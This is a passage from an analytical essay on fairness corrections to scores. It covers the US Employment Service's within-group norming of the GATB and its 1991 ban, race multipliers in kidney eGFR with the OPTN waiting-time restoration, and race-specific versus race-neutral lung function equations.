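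Some corrections rest on moral choices that few people would dispute, such as restoring one group's marks after a clerk secretly lowered them last year. Disagreement grows when the wrong is older, its link to today's scores is less direct and the correction disadvantages other people. *Issues in Equity and Law*, a chapter of a 1989 National Academies report, describes the American dispute about preferential treatment, in which both sides believed in equal opportunity but disagreed about what it required. Opponents appealed to equality under the law, individual merit and the unfairness of harming innocent White applicants. Supporters replied that centuries of slavery and segregation had harmed Black Americans as a group, so ending discrimination would not by itself give them an equal chance. President Lyndon Johnson made this argument in 1965, when he compared ending discrimination alone to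 freeing someone who had been in chains for years and expecting them to win a race.

The weakest part of the argument is its scope. Lecture notes from Portland State University on a 1994 article by the psychologists Sackett and Wilk list several reasons for adjusting test scores. An employer may want a more diverse workforce, or may have found that the test predicts less accurately for one group. It may also believe that a disadvantaged group should not bear most of the errors of an imperfect test. None of these reasons requires an estimate of how people would have scored in a different past, so any contested values in such corrections must come from something other than that estimate.

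### Corrections that only repair measurement

Many corrections, such as a lender adding missing repayments to its files, arguably involve no moral choice because they only make a score more accurate. Poe and El Mestari (2023) argue in *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* that researchers obscure the difference between these corrections and moral ones by using "bias" for any departure from similarity between groups as well as for statistical bias, so that even a true value can count as biased. Poe and El Mestari think that researchers who reject a true value for this reason are presenting a moral judgement as a statistical finding.

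This objection is right about corrections that only repair measurement. The lender does choose to predict repayment instead of, say, how much a loan would help the borrower. But after that choice, whether the added records improve the prediction is a factual question.

However, fewer corrections are pure repairs than their supporters sometimes suggest. The test that the carpenters took slightly overpredicted the performance of Black workers. If accuracy had been the only aim, a correction would have lowered Black applicants' scores a little. The government raised them, so it must have had another aim.

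### Leaving the scores alone

Defenders of corrections often reply that leaving scores uncorrected is also a choice. In *The Myth in the Methodology*, Green and Hu (2018) give the example of criminal courts, where even an accurate risk score can lead judges to punish Black defendants for having lived in conditions that make crime more likely.

An employer who hires from the top of a list relies on the principle that jobs should go to the people who will probably do them best. Most people accept this principle for most jobs, but it is still a judgement about who should get what. The National Academies similarly call meritocracy "a construct and not a description of objective reality". Poe and El Mestari would answer that an accurate score only describes the world, whereas a correction for fairness prescribes how the world should be. They are right about the score, but an employer who uses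 it to decide whom to hire is also applying a view of how jobs should be distributed.

As the reply shows, no option is free of values, but some may still be harder to justify than others. An employer that leaves scores alone does not have to guess how people would have scored if history had been different, or explain to a rejected applicant why someone with a lower score got the job. Green and Hu also deny that the lack of a neutral outcome makes every outcome equally legitimate.

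### Two assumptions about what scores measure

Friedler and colleagues show how an institution's beliefs about things it cannot observe lead it to one standard of fairness or another. They separate three sets of facts, which they call spaces:

- The construct space contains the traits that should matter to the decision, such as an applicant's determination.
- The observed space contains the measurements that stand in for those traits, such as answers to a survey about determination.
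- The decision space contains the outcomes, such as a predicted grade or an offer of a place.

One definition of fairness is treating similar people similarly. More exactly, if two people differ by at most ε in the construct space, the decisions about them should differ by at most ε′. But the institution has only the observed space, so it has to assume something about how the two spaces are related.

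A correction could rest on the assumption that "what you see is what you get", meaning that the measurements are accurate. Suppose measurement changes the difference between any two people by at most a small amount δ, and the decision rule changes it by at most a further small amount δ′. Two people who truly differ by ε will then appear to differ by at most ε + δ and will get decisions that differ by at most ε + δ + δ′. A rule that treats similar-looking people similarly is therefore fair to people who really are similar. However, Friedler and colleagues prove that yes-or-no decisions cannot be fair in this strict sense, because two almost identical people will always fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

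The institution could instead assume that "we're all equal", meaning that the groups are nearly alike in the construct space. Any large gap in the measurements must then come from a process that distorts some groups more than others, which Friedler and colleagues call structural bias. They prove that, under this assumption, the institution avoids discrimination by giving the groups similar decisions overall.

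The assumption that measurements are accurate supports equal treatment, while the assumption that groups are equal supports equal outcomes. The survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) uses this link to classify methods by whether they aim for equal treatment or equal outcomes. Binns argues in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) that the assumption of accurate measurement also fits calibration, which allows groups to have different results when their base rates differ. Error-rate balance is harder to match to either assumption because it compares people with the same recorded outcome, so it relies on accurate outcome records even if the scores are distorted.

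When measurements differ between groups, at most one of the two assumptions can be true, and both may be false. Suppose the true gap is 4 points and the test shows 10. An institution that leaves the scores alone penalises the lower-scoring group by 6 points too many. One that removes the whole gap also removes 4 points of real difference, which disadvantages the higher-scoring group. Friedler and colleagues describe a case like this and conclude that both policies discriminate. The right correction would be 6 points, but the institution can't know that without knowing the true gap. In *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022), the true data are the grades that students should have received if there had been no discrimination, which is the same estimate that was missing from the argument about past wrongs.

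Poe and El Mestari criticise the whole model because nobody can observe the construct space. They add that many institutions care about the measured thing itself. A lender, for example, may want to know who will default and have no interest in a deeper trait called creditworthiness. This is a good point about such a lender, because the assumption of accurate measurement is then almost true by definition. It is a weaker objection to the model in general, since Friedler and colleagues agree that the construct space is unobservable and advise designers to state what they assume about it.

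The assumption that "we're all equal" can also be moral instead of factual. Friedler and colleagues note that someone may believe that groups differ in ability because of things outside people's control, such as local schools, and that this difference should not affect the decision. The mathematics is the same either way, but a new study that finds real differences in skill would refute only the factual belief.

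According to the National Academies, US federal employment policy had relied on an assumption of this kind, usually without saying so: that ability and preparation were similar across groups. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court wrote that fair hiring should in time produce a workforce roughly representative of the local population. The National Academies thought the assumption did not describe current skills accurately, since tests and measures of job performance showed substantial differences between groups. They considered such differences unsurprising after centuries of disadvantage. A person could accept this evidence and still think that employers should treat the groups as equal.

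### How the Employment Service adjusted its test

The carpenters' test was the General Aptitude Test Battery. The US Employment Service, part of the Department of Labor, provided it to state employment offices, which referred job seekers to employers. The offices had made little use of it for decades. By 1980, according to Gottfredson, new research had convinced the Service that the test could help predict performance in almost any job, that it was not biased against Black or Hispanic applicants, and that wider use would raise national productivity.

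But Black applicants scored about one standard deviation below White applicants on average, and Hispanic applicants about half a standard deviation below. Offices that referred people by raw score would have sent employers few Black applicants, and the employers could have faced claims of disparate impact. The Service expected most employers to avoid the test for this reason.

In 1981 it introduced within-group norming, which replaces a raw score with the person's percentile rank in their own group. It had separate conversion tables for Black applicants, Hispanic applicants and everyone else, mostly White and Asian people, in each of five families of jobs. In the family that included many skilled jobs, a raw score of 300 became:

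| Group | Percentile |
|---|---|
| Black | 79 |
| Hispanic | 62 |
| Other | 38 |

The offices then referred people in order of percentile. A Black applicant with a raw score of 300 therefore ranked ahead of White applicants with the same score and some with higher scores. In another family of jobs, a Black applicant needed a raw score of 283 to reach the 70th percentile, while a White applicant needed 327.

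The Service wanted within-group norming to serve both productivity and equity. It knew that norming would make the test less useful for picking the best workers. But it expected employers to balance their workforces by race anyway, and thought they would lose more productivity doing so without the test. Gottfredson, though a critic of the policy, agrees that within-group norming reduces accuracy less than any other way of getting equal referral rates. Norming served equity by giving Black and Hispanic job seekers the same chance of referral as everyone else.

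This policy does not fully match either of Friedler and colleagues' assumptions. The Service believed the test was accurate enough to predict performance without bias, but it aimed for the result that would be fair if the groups were equal. This belief and aim are consistent only if the Service had a moral or practical reason to treat the groups as equal. Friedler and colleagues allow for this by saying that their assumptions can be strategic choices as well as beliefs.

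The conversion tables also contained a judgement about which groups should get an adjustment. Family income made no difference, so a Black applicant from a rich family got the full adjustment and a White applicant from a poor family got none. The Service had no separate table for Native American applicants, although a committee of the National Academies later recommended adjusting their scores too.

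Some of the Service's choices were technical mistakes under any view of fairness. It based the tables on people who already had jobs, although the offices would use the tables for applicants. It also calculated the gap between groups by pooling workers from different jobs, when it should have compared people within each job and then averaged the results. In the committee's worked example, pooling gives a gap of 7 points even though the gap within each job is 6.

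Applicants knew little about this. Reason's *Civil Rights* (1991), a hostile magazine article, describes a man who took the test in Virginia in 1989. A handout told him that his percentile would compare him with everyone in the country who had taken the test. The committee considered it "deceptive" to give applicants these percentiles without mentioning the separate norms.

### How the definition of fairness sets the size of the correction

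In 1986 the Justice Department challenged the policy as intentional racial discrimination. The two departments agreed that the Service would stop expanding it until a committee of the National Academies had studied the test. The committee's report, *Fairness in Employment Testing* (National Research Council, 1989), supported adjusting scores but recommended changing the Service's method.

The committee found that the test predicted job performance only modestly. Its average correlation with supervisors' ratings was about 0.3, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. With a correlation that low, even large differences in scores are weak evidence of how well any one worker will do. A worker who scores at the 84th percentile has a 62% chance of being better than average at the job, compared with 38% for one at the 16th percentile.

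As in the carpenter example, an imperfect test rejects a larger share of the good workers in a group with lower average scores. As an alternative to within-group norming, the committee described what it called performance-based scoring, which would remove only this disadvantage. It adds (1 − r²)m to each score in the lower-scoring group, where r is the correlation between the test and job performance and m is the gap in average scores.

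The formula follows from a simple model. Suppose that test scores and job performance each have a standard deviation of 1 within each group, that their correlation is r, and that a given score predicts the same performance in both groups. If a group's average score is μ, its average performance is rμ. Among its members who perform at level j, the average score is then

μ + r(j − rμ) = (1 − r²)μ + rj.

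The term rj is the same for both groups. If their average scores differ by m, the scores of equally good workers from the two groups will therefore differ by (1 − r²)m on average. Adding that amount to the lower-scoring group's scores removes this difference.

When r = 0.3, the formula removes 1 − 0.09 = 91% of the gap. It removes 96% when r = 0.2 and 84% when r = 0.4, and about 90% of the jobs studied had an r between those two values. With a perfect test, it would remove none of the gap, because equally good workers would already have equal scores.

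Other definitions of fairness lead to different corrections. The psychologist Thorndike proposed in 1971 that groups should be selected in proportion to their rates of success on the job. The Portland State notes explain that this makes a test unfair if groups differ more in their scores than in their performance. In the model above, the gap in performance is rm, so shrinking the gap in scores to match it would remove 1 − r of the gap. With r = 0.3, the definitions give:

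| Definition of fairness | Share of the gap removed |
|---|---|
| A given score predicts the same performance in each group | 0% |
| Groups differ as much in scores as in performance | 70% |
| Equally good workers have the same average score | 91% |
| Groups have the same average score | 100% |

The test, the applicants and the jobs are the same in every row, so the definition alone changes the correction from nothing to the whole gap. These calculations do not use an estimate of how people would have scored without past wrongs, since an analyst can measure both r and m. The argument about missing estimates therefore does not apply to the committee's formula. The formula's value judgement is that good workers should have an equal chance whatever their group, even if a given score then predicts different performance in different groups.

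### The committee's qualified support

At the correlations the committee found, performance-based scoring and within-group norming gave almost the same results. In one simulation, the offices refer the top 20% of majority applicants. They refer only 4% of minority applicants if they use raw scores, compared with 20% under within-group norming and 19% under performance-based scoring. Either adjustment lowers the correlation between scores and job performance only from 0.22 to 0.20. In a less favourable simulation, where the test overpredicts the performance of minority workers, the correlation falls from 0.23 to 0.18 or 0.19. The committee thought the fall from 0.22 to 0.20 was trivial when an employer took one applicant in three, but could matter much more when there were ten or twenty good candidates for each opening.

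It concluded that using raw scores would harm minority applicants far out of proportion to the gain in performance. It slightly preferred within-group norming because that method was easier to use, but noted that performance-based scoring might be easier to defend in court, since its adjustment would shrink if the test improved.

To give employers and applicants more information, the committee also proposed reporting two scores for each person: a percentile within a named comparison group, and the person's chance of being a better-than-average worker. A Black applicant and a White applicant who were both at the 50th percentile of their own groups would have chances of 40% and 50%, respectively. An employer could then see both the adjustment and how weakly the test predicted job performance.

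The committee also suggested a compromise on referrals. An office would refer everyone who qualified by either raw or adjusted score. In the committee's example, an employer who asks for four candidates gets six. No White applicant loses a referral, but the employer still has only two jobs to fill, so the additional candidates can reduce White applicants' chances of being hired. The employer, instead of the government, then has to choose between the standards.

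### What the critics said

Many personnel psychologists objected to the report, and several accused the committee of presenting a political preference as science. Gottfredson pointed out that the professional testing standards of 1985 treated bias as a technical matter but left fairness to social and political judgement. But the committee had written that the unequal burden of errors "provides scientific grounds" for raising minority scores.

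The critics were right about that phrase. Data can show that good Black workers fail the test more often, but not that this matters more than hiring the workers with the highest predicted performance. Elsewhere the committee was more careful, calling both kinds of adjustment race-conscious and saying that technical considerations alone could not settle what was fair. Gottfredson also accepted that selection involves value judgements, and wanted decision-makers to state them openly by putting a value on each kind of correct and mistaken decision for each group. In her simulation of the carpenters, six more good workers and twelve more poor ones passed with an adjustment, so it would be worthwhile only if the benefit of passing one more good worker was more than twice the harm of passing one more poor worker.

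Another objection was that "good worker" is too broad a category. The committee's comparison treats everyone above a cut-off as equally able, from the barely adequate to the exceptional. Gottfredson argued that good White workers tended to perform better than good Black workers, so the two groups did not necessarily deserve the same chance of referral. This is a serious problem for comparisons based on a cut-off, including the one the committee made with the carpenters, but less of a problem for the formula, which compares workers at the same level of performance.

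Critics also disputed the value of r. They argued that the committee had chosen statistical methods that made the test look less accurate than it was, and Gottfredson cites later research that supports their argument. This is a factual dispute, but it affects the size of the correction. If the true correlation were 0.5, the formula would remove 75% of the gap instead of 91%, which is still a large adjustment.

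The hardest objection for the committee was that its remedy did not match the harm. Every group includes good workers with low scores, and the test mistakenly rejects White ones too. But the adjustment went to all Black and Hispanic applicants and nobody else. Because the offices referred people from the top of the list, the adjustment also helped minority applicants with fairly high scores more than those with the lowest scores, who were the most likely to be rejected by mistake.

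The committee agreed that the errors came from low scores and not from race itself. It justified helping only some low scorers by arguing that the failings of a test should not fall more heavily on groups "already burdened by the effects of past and present discrimination". Past wrongs therefore determine who gets the adjustment, though not its size. The best defence of that choice comes from the legal scholar Burke Marshall, cited in the committee's discussion of equity. He argued that discrimination had harmed Black Americans as a people, so a remedy should not be limited to individuals who could prove that they were victims.

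Gottfredson replied that the committee had given no weight to the rights of applicants with higher scores who lost their places. The committee did consider these applicants when it proposed referring people who qualified under either method, so that no White applicant would lose a referral. But it also endorsed using adjusted scores alone, which would mean that some White applicants lost referrals. It defended the adjustments by citing the unequal burden of errors and the small loss in productivity. Neither point addresses the objection that these applicants had a right to equal treatment.

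### The ban

According to Gottfredson, the committee's success led to the policy's defeat. Staff at the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, began using the committee's reasoning to press large companies to adjust their tests. The committee's definition of fairness also appeared in documents accompanying a 1990 civil rights bill. The president vetoed the bill, and the documents then attracted public attention. When the bill's sponsors tried again in 1991, they were already struggling to deny that it would create racial quotas, so they agreed to ban the adjustments.

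Section 106 of the Civil Rights Act of 1991 made it unlawful to adjust employment test scores, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It banned both performance-based scoring and within-group norming, so the difference between removing 91% and 100% of the gap no longer mattered. The Department of Labor had already proposed to suspend the test for two years while it looked for ways to make the test more accurate. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights noted in 1993 that anyone who kept using the test without adjustments had no clear guidance about whether it would survive a legal challenge.

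Employers still wanted to avoid disparate impact, and some psychologists turned to a method called banding, which treats applicants as equal if their scores are too close for the test to distinguish reliably. The employer sets the width of the band by deciding how much certainty to demand. For one common test, Gottfredson gives a width of 0.81 standard deviations at 90% confidence, 0.96 at 95% and 1.26 at 99%. The average gap between Black and White scores on that test was 0.97. An employer using a conventional level of confidence could therefore treat two people as equal even if their scores were as far apart as the two groups' averages. According to the Portland State notes, banding survived legal challenges, but employers could not favour minority applicants within a band.

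### Which kind of change ended the practice

A correction can become outdated because the population changes, a factual premise turns out to be wrong, values or laws change, or the original wrong has been put right. There is little sign that the population changed in this case, since the committee still found a gap of about 0.9 standard deviations between Black and majority scores in 1989. The policy's opponents also did not claim that past wrongs had been put right. One of them, Gottfredson, described large differences in skills and life circumstances, which she found distressing.

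The evidence about the test's accuracy did change. The committee found that the test was less accurate than the Service had claimed, and critics thought the committee had underestimated its accuracy. But the committee's formula made the adjustment slightly larger for a less accurate test and smaller for a more accurate one, so neither view was a reason to end adjustments altogether.

The practice ended because the law changed, but it is less clear that people's values had changed. The Justice Department had already called the policy illegal in 1986, and the Civil Rights Act of 1964 had contained language against preferential treatment from the start. Most applicants had never known that the government was adjusting their scores, so the public had not agreed to the practice in 1981 and then changed its mind ten years later. Many supporters of the ban may have opposed such adjustments all along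 and only learned of the practice when Congress began to argue about it.

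## When the facts behind a correction are revised

The Employment Service normed its test by race so that each group would have the same chance of a referral, whereas American medical researchers added race to their formulas to make estimates more accurate. Many have since removed it. Vyas and Levy (2026), in *From Recommendation to Reality*, count at least eight clinical formulas that have lost their race adjustment since 2020. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes a growing number of specialties and institutions moving away from such tools.

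Doctors can measure kidney function directly and check a formula's estimate against the result. Vyas and Levy point out that no such check exists for the lungs, which is one reason why doctors accepted the change to the kidney formula faster.

### The kidney multiplier

Healthy kidneys clear creatinine, a waste product of muscle, from the blood. A laboratory measures how much creatinine remains, and a formula combines that level with the patient's age and sex to give an estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), in millilitres per minute. More creatinine gives a lower estimate, which indicates worse kidney function.

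Studies in the 1990s found higher creatinine levels in Black participants. According to HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*, the researchers attributed this to greater average muscle mass. If they were right, a high creatinine level would make a Black patient's kidney disease look worse than it was, and formulas that estimate kidney function should raise the estimate to compensate. The MDRD equation multiplied a Black patient's estimate by 1.21, and a later equation, CKD-EPI, multiplied it by 1.159.

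The multiplier corrected for statistical bias, and it relied on race being a good guide to how much creatinine a person makes. In *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, Horsfall, Bondaronek and colleagues (2025) call the muscle explanation a conjecture and describe race as an imprecise proxy for both genes and environment. A slightly built Black patient got the same increase as a muscular one, and a muscular White patient got none.

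The increase mattered most to people who needed a transplant. Waiting time is a major factor in who gets the next kidney from a deceased donor. A patient who is not yet on dialysis starts to build up waiting time only when the eGFR is 20 or lower. The multiplier could keep a Black patient above that limit:

| eGFR without a multiplier | Multiplied by 1.159 | Multiplied by 1.21 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 23.2 | 24.2 |
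| 18 | 20.9 | 21.8 |
| 17 | 19.7 | 20.6 |
| 16 | 18.5 | 19.4 |

A Black woman whose eGFR is 18 without the multiplier has an eGFR of 20.9 with the newer multiplier. That is above the cutoff of 20, so she can't start building up waiting time until her kidneys get worse. A White woman of the same age with the same creatinine level would already be building it up. The Black woman qualifies only when her unadjusted eGFR falls to 20/1.159 = 17.3, or to 16.5 with the older multiplier. If it falls by two points a year, it takes about 16 months to drop from 20 to 17.3 and about 21 months to drop from 20 to 16.5.

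Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, found that among 1,658 Black adults with chronic kidney disease, estimates fell below 20 sooner without the race term. They also found that the common estimates did not match directly measured kidney function well. Someone could therefore lose a year of waiting time over a difference of one or two points, even though the estimate was too rough to justify that distinction.

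### Giving back the lost time

In 2021 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new equation that uses only creatinine, age and sex. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for the American waiting list, barred formulas with a race term from July 27, 2022. The ban did not give back the waiting time people had already lost, so the network's board voted that December to restore it. *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants* (Oza, 2026) describes this as the first effort of its kind to undo the harm as well as replace the formula.

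The second policy took effect on January 5, 2023, according to *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (Poff, 2025), a briefing for the network's board. Hospitals had until January 3, 2024 to review everyone on their lists and must still assess each new candidate. Some accounts give other dates. *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation*, a press release from Mass General Brigham, a hospital group whose researchers studied the policy, puts the announcement in December 2023, weeks before the hospitals' deadline. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* gives July 2022, which is when the network banned the old formulas.

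Lyden, Miller and colleagues describe the rule in *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*. A hospital must document a past test in which the candidate's eGFR was above 20 with the race term but would have been 20 or lower without it. The network then counts waiting time from the date of that test. The woman whose eGFR was 20.9 with the race term and 18 without it would qualify, and her waiting time would start on the day of her blood test.

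The network has to use race again to undo a racial adjustment. Poff explains that a candidate must be listed as Black or African American, and hospitals now need written procedures for confirming this. To get the credit, the candidate must also have a test result that the old formula pushed above the limit, whereas the Employment Service's norming gave the adjustment to every Black applicant.

### Whether the gain lasted

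Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues evaluated the policy in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in March 2026. They used an interrupted time series on data from January 2022 to June 2025, estimating the trend before the policy and then checking for a jump or a new trend afterwards. HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026) reports that 56,344 of the 181,314 adult candidates were Black and that 21,119 candidates received extra waiting time, with a median credit of 1.7 years. The middle half of the credits ranged from 0.9 to 3.0 years, and the largest was more than 21 years.

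When the policy began, transplants among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 7.0). The rate among other candidates did not change significantly, and neither did the rate of transplants from living donors in either group. This supports the view that the extra waiting time caused the rise, because living donors usually choose who receives their kidney, whatever that person's place on the list.

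The transplant rate among Black candidates then fell by 0.10 per 1,000 listings each month. If it fell steadily until June 2025, the total decline was about 3 per 1,000, more than half of the original rise. But the rate among other candidates fell at the same pace without having risen first, so Black candidates kept their relative gain, and the cause of the decline was probably something that affected everyone. Pranav Garimella of the American Kidney Fund told HCPLive that the curve had flattened because the policy had made up for a historical wrong. He thinks the remaining problem is getting patients onto the list, since poverty and other barriers can keep them off it even with a correct eGFR.

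Two other analyses had similar results. Lyden and colleagues followed 166,099 candidates over the 14 months before and the 14 months after the policy, adjusting for differences such as age, diagnosis and time on dialysis. The rate of transplants from deceased donors rose for Black candidates but not for similar candidates of other races. *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report* (Li, 2024) compared the two years before the July 2022 ban with the two years after it. Black patients' share of all kidney transplants rose from 28.4% to 30.2%, and the share of Black candidates who joined the list before starting dialysis rose from 25.4% to 28.6%. Li cannot separate the effect of the new formula from that of the restored waiting time, because the two policies overlapped. Deaths on the waiting list fell among Black candidates, but also in every other group.

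Garimella stresses that the policy did not reduce transplants for people of other races. Li's figures are consistent with this, but the policy still moved some patients ahead of others, as any change to the order of a waiting list must. The effect on other patients is hard to see because hospitals performed more kidney transplants overall, 54,621 in the second period compared with 49,296 in the first. The number for White patients could therefore rise even as their share fell from 42.6% to 40.0%. If Black patients' share had stayed the same, about 980 of the transplants they received over the two years would have gone to other patients.

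Many patients whom the old formula may have harmed received no credit because they lacked the old laboratory results needed to prove the delay. In *A Single-Center Assessment*, 274 Black patients at one hospital were eligible for a review. Of these, 109 received credit and 104 did not have the necessary records. Nine had died. Nationally, 32% of Black candidates' listings received credit in the first year, according to research by Jesse Schold described in *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting* (Glasgow, 2026). The share varied between hospitals. Schold suggests that people with better access to care had more old test results to submit. If so, the remedy did the least for patients who had rarely seen a doctor.

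The network has since tightened the procedure. OPTN's *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (2025) describes added requirements for hospitals assessing candidates, which took effect on September 10, 2025. According to Poff's briefing, hospitals must write down which records they will search and tell each candidate whether they found any evidence. These rules may reduce the differences between hospitals, but they can't help where the necessary blood test was never done.

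### Race-specific values for the lungs

In a lung function test called spirometry, a patient breathes out as hard as possible into a machine that records how much air comes out in the first second and in total. Doctors compare these amounts with reference values, the amounts they would expect from a healthy person of the same age, height and sex. Race-specific equations also take race into account. They give lower reference values for Black patients because studies have found that Black people's lung function is 12 to 15% lower than that of White people of the same age, sex and height (Zavorsky, Elkinany and colleagues, 2025, *Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations*).

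Suppose two men of the same age and height, one Black and one White, each breathe out 3.0 litres. A race-specific equation might give an expected value of 4.0 litres for the White man and 13% less, about 3.5 litres, for the Black man. The White man's result is 75% of his expected value, and the Black man's is 86% of his. With a single expected value of 3.75 litres, both results would be 80%. Switching to the single value would make the Black man look less healthy and the White man healthier, although neither man's lungs have changed.

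The kidney multiplier raised Black patients' results, while the lung equations lowered the standard for comparison. Both made Black patients look healthier than White patients with the same measurement, as did the race norms in the American football concussion settlement. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Researchers tried to fix a racist lung test. It got complicated* describes a worker with severe symptoms but normal test results. When he told his doctors that one of his parents was White, they changed his recorded race from Black to White, and the same test then showed a significant disability.

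Horsfall and colleagues trace the practice to Samuel Cartwright, a nineteenth-century plantation doctor who found lower lung function in enslaved Black people than in free White people and took this as proof that Black people were fit for slavery. A 1974 study of asbestos workers found a gap of 13% but did not properly account for differences in living conditions. Manufacturers later built a version of that figure into spirometers around the world. This history is a reason to distrust the usual explanation for the gap, but it does not establish the correct one.

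In April 2023 the American Thoracic Society, the main US professional body for lung doctors, recommended replacing the race-specific equations with one called GLI Global. The new equation averages across racial groups and applies the same reference values to everyone of the same age, height and sex.

### Who gains and who loses

Switching to the race-neutral equations reclassifies many people. In *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients*, Vyas, Zhao and colleagues (2025) applied both sets of equations to old tests from a Boston hospital. With the race-neutral equations, 19.2% of Black patients moved from normal to abnormal on at least one measure, and 15.0% of White patients moved from abnormal to normal.

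*Researchers Compare Race-Based, Race-Neutral Lung Function Equations*, a summary of a modelling study, and Horsfall and colleagues give projections for what would follow from such changes in the United States:

| Result of the change | Black people | White people |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses of impairment without blocked airways | Up 141% | Down 69% |
| Veterans' annual disability payments | Up by more than $1 billion | Down by $0.5 billion |
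| Eligibility for compensation based on impairment | About doubles | Falls by 25% |
| Rejections from jobs such as firefighting | Rise | Fall |
| Wait for a lung transplant | 4.3 days shorter | 1.1 days longer |

An abnormal result can help a Black patient get treatment or compensation, but it can also make the same patient lose a job. It may also affect cancer treatment. Horsfall and colleagues cite a study in which American surgeons considered hypothetical cases. The share who would refer a Black patient for lung cancer surgery fell from 79% with the race-specific result to 53% with the race-neutral one, probably because surgeons hesitate to remove part of a lung that already seems weak. These cases were hypothetical, and surgeons might decide differently once they get used to the new numbers.

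The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for veterans and pays them disability benefits, paused its own change because of the research on benefits and surgery, after about 30% of its laboratories had switched. The department had quickly adopted the race-free kidney equation in 2021, so it had no general objection to removing race, but it wanted more evidence about how this change would affect veterans. Vyas and Levy reply that such effects are a reason to train surgeons and monitor results, and that a change in benefits would be "an overdue recalibration". Their reply depends on the new equation identifying disability more accurately. If it doesn't, some White veterans would lose money because of a mistake.

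### The case that race-neutral equations misclassify patients

Zavorsky and colleagues argue that removing race from the equations makes diagnosis worse. Among 9,147 patients at a hospital in California, they found that equations with race fitted the data better than equations without it. They then tested the race-neutral equation on airway obstruction, a narrowing that slows airflow. Of the Black patients it identified as having an obstruction, 45% were false positives, and it missed 27% of the Black patients who did have one.

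Zavorsky and colleagues calculated these rates using the race-specific equation as the benchmark, so whenever the two equations disagreed, they counted the race-neutral one as wrong. The rates therefore measure disagreement between the equations and cannot show which is better at finding disease. The evidence on fit does not have this problem, but the improvement was small. Adding race reduced the typical error in predicted lung volume from 0.36 to 0.33 litres, and one of the two statistical tests found no significant difference.

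Vyas and colleagues looked for evidence outside the equations by following patients over time. If the newly abnormal Black patients have lung disease, their lungs should deteriorate faster than those of healthy patients. The amount of air the newly abnormal group could breathe out in one second fell by 2.06% a year, compared with 1.59% for Black patients who were normal under both equations and 1.89% for those who were abnormal under both. This fits the idea that the old equation missed real disease, but the differences were not statistically significant. The total amount of air patients could breathe out showed no such pattern, falling by 1.08% a year in the newly abnormal group and 1.16% in the group that was normal under both equations. Vyas and Levy later called this evidence "reassuring" without mentioning how uncertain it was.

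The modelling study behind the projections compared how well the two sets of equations predicted symptoms, use of health care, new disease and death. It found little difference, so neither supporters of race-specific equations nor supporters of the new equation can claim much greater accuracy on these measures.

### How clinicians' views changed

In a 2021 survey, most clinicians preferred race-specific lung equations. Brems, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Current Practices and Preferences Regarding Race and Spirometry Interpretation*, surveyed American lung specialists between February and May 2024, about a year after the Thoracic Society's recommendation. In that survey, 9% wanted to use race-specific equations alone, while 64% wanted race-neutral ones.

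The two surveys covered different groups, so the change in results doesn't show that the same doctors changed their minds. The 2021 survey covered trainees and the directors of their programmes, whereas Brems and colleagues contacted specialists through two lung disease charities. Of the 231 people contacted, 66 replied, so the 9% represents six people. Almost all of the respondents worked in academic medicine, where new guidelines tend to spread faster. Brems and colleagues also found that respondents whose laboratories had already switched to race-neutral equations had about five times the odds of supporting them. Using the equations may have persuaded these respondents, or laboratories may have switched because their doctors already supported the change.

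The shift is still large enough that some of it is probably real. A separate survey of division directors found that 66% of their institutions had moved to race-neutral interpretation within six months of the recommendation. Some supporters did not fully understand the change. About half of the respondents in 2024 correctly answered both questions about how each kind of equation would affect otherwise similar Black and White patients.

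When asked for the main advantage of race-neutral equations, 48% of respondents mentioned equity, fairness or bias, and 40% mentioned accuracy or better classification of disease. The most common worry, raised by 25%, was that the equations would misclassify patients. Doctors on both sides were therefore making factual claims, and many supporters were also making a claim about fairness.

### What evidence settled and what values settled

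The evidence established that the multiplier in the kidney formula delayed Black patients' eligibility for waiting time. It also weakened the case for the multiplier, because the muscle explanation had little support and the estimates matched measured kidney function poorly. But a formula without race would not necessarily be more accurate for every group. If Black patients do, on average, have better kidney function than White patients with the same creatinine level, a single formula must be wrong on average for at least one of the groups. The choice then depends on which error is worse. Overestimating kidney function can delay a transplant, while underestimating it can give someone waiting time too early, putting other people on the list at a disadvantage.

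The decision to restore waiting time depended even more on values. The network could have changed the formula for future patients and left the old dates unchanged. Its board decided that people should not continue to be disadvantaged by an estimate it now considered unfair, and it accepted that others would move down the list. No study of creatinine could have shown that this was right, although the later evaluations could show whether the policy did what the board intended.

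The evidence on lung function was less conclusive. It showed that adding race does little to improve the prediction of illness, which removed the main practical argument for race-specific equations. But it did not show how much of the gap in lung function comes from harm, a problem the employer with a ten-point gap in test scores also faced. If pollution and poverty reduced Black patients' lung function, a race-specific equation treats that damage as normal. But if some of the gap comes from harmless differences in body shape, a race-neutral equation will label some healthy Black people as ill.

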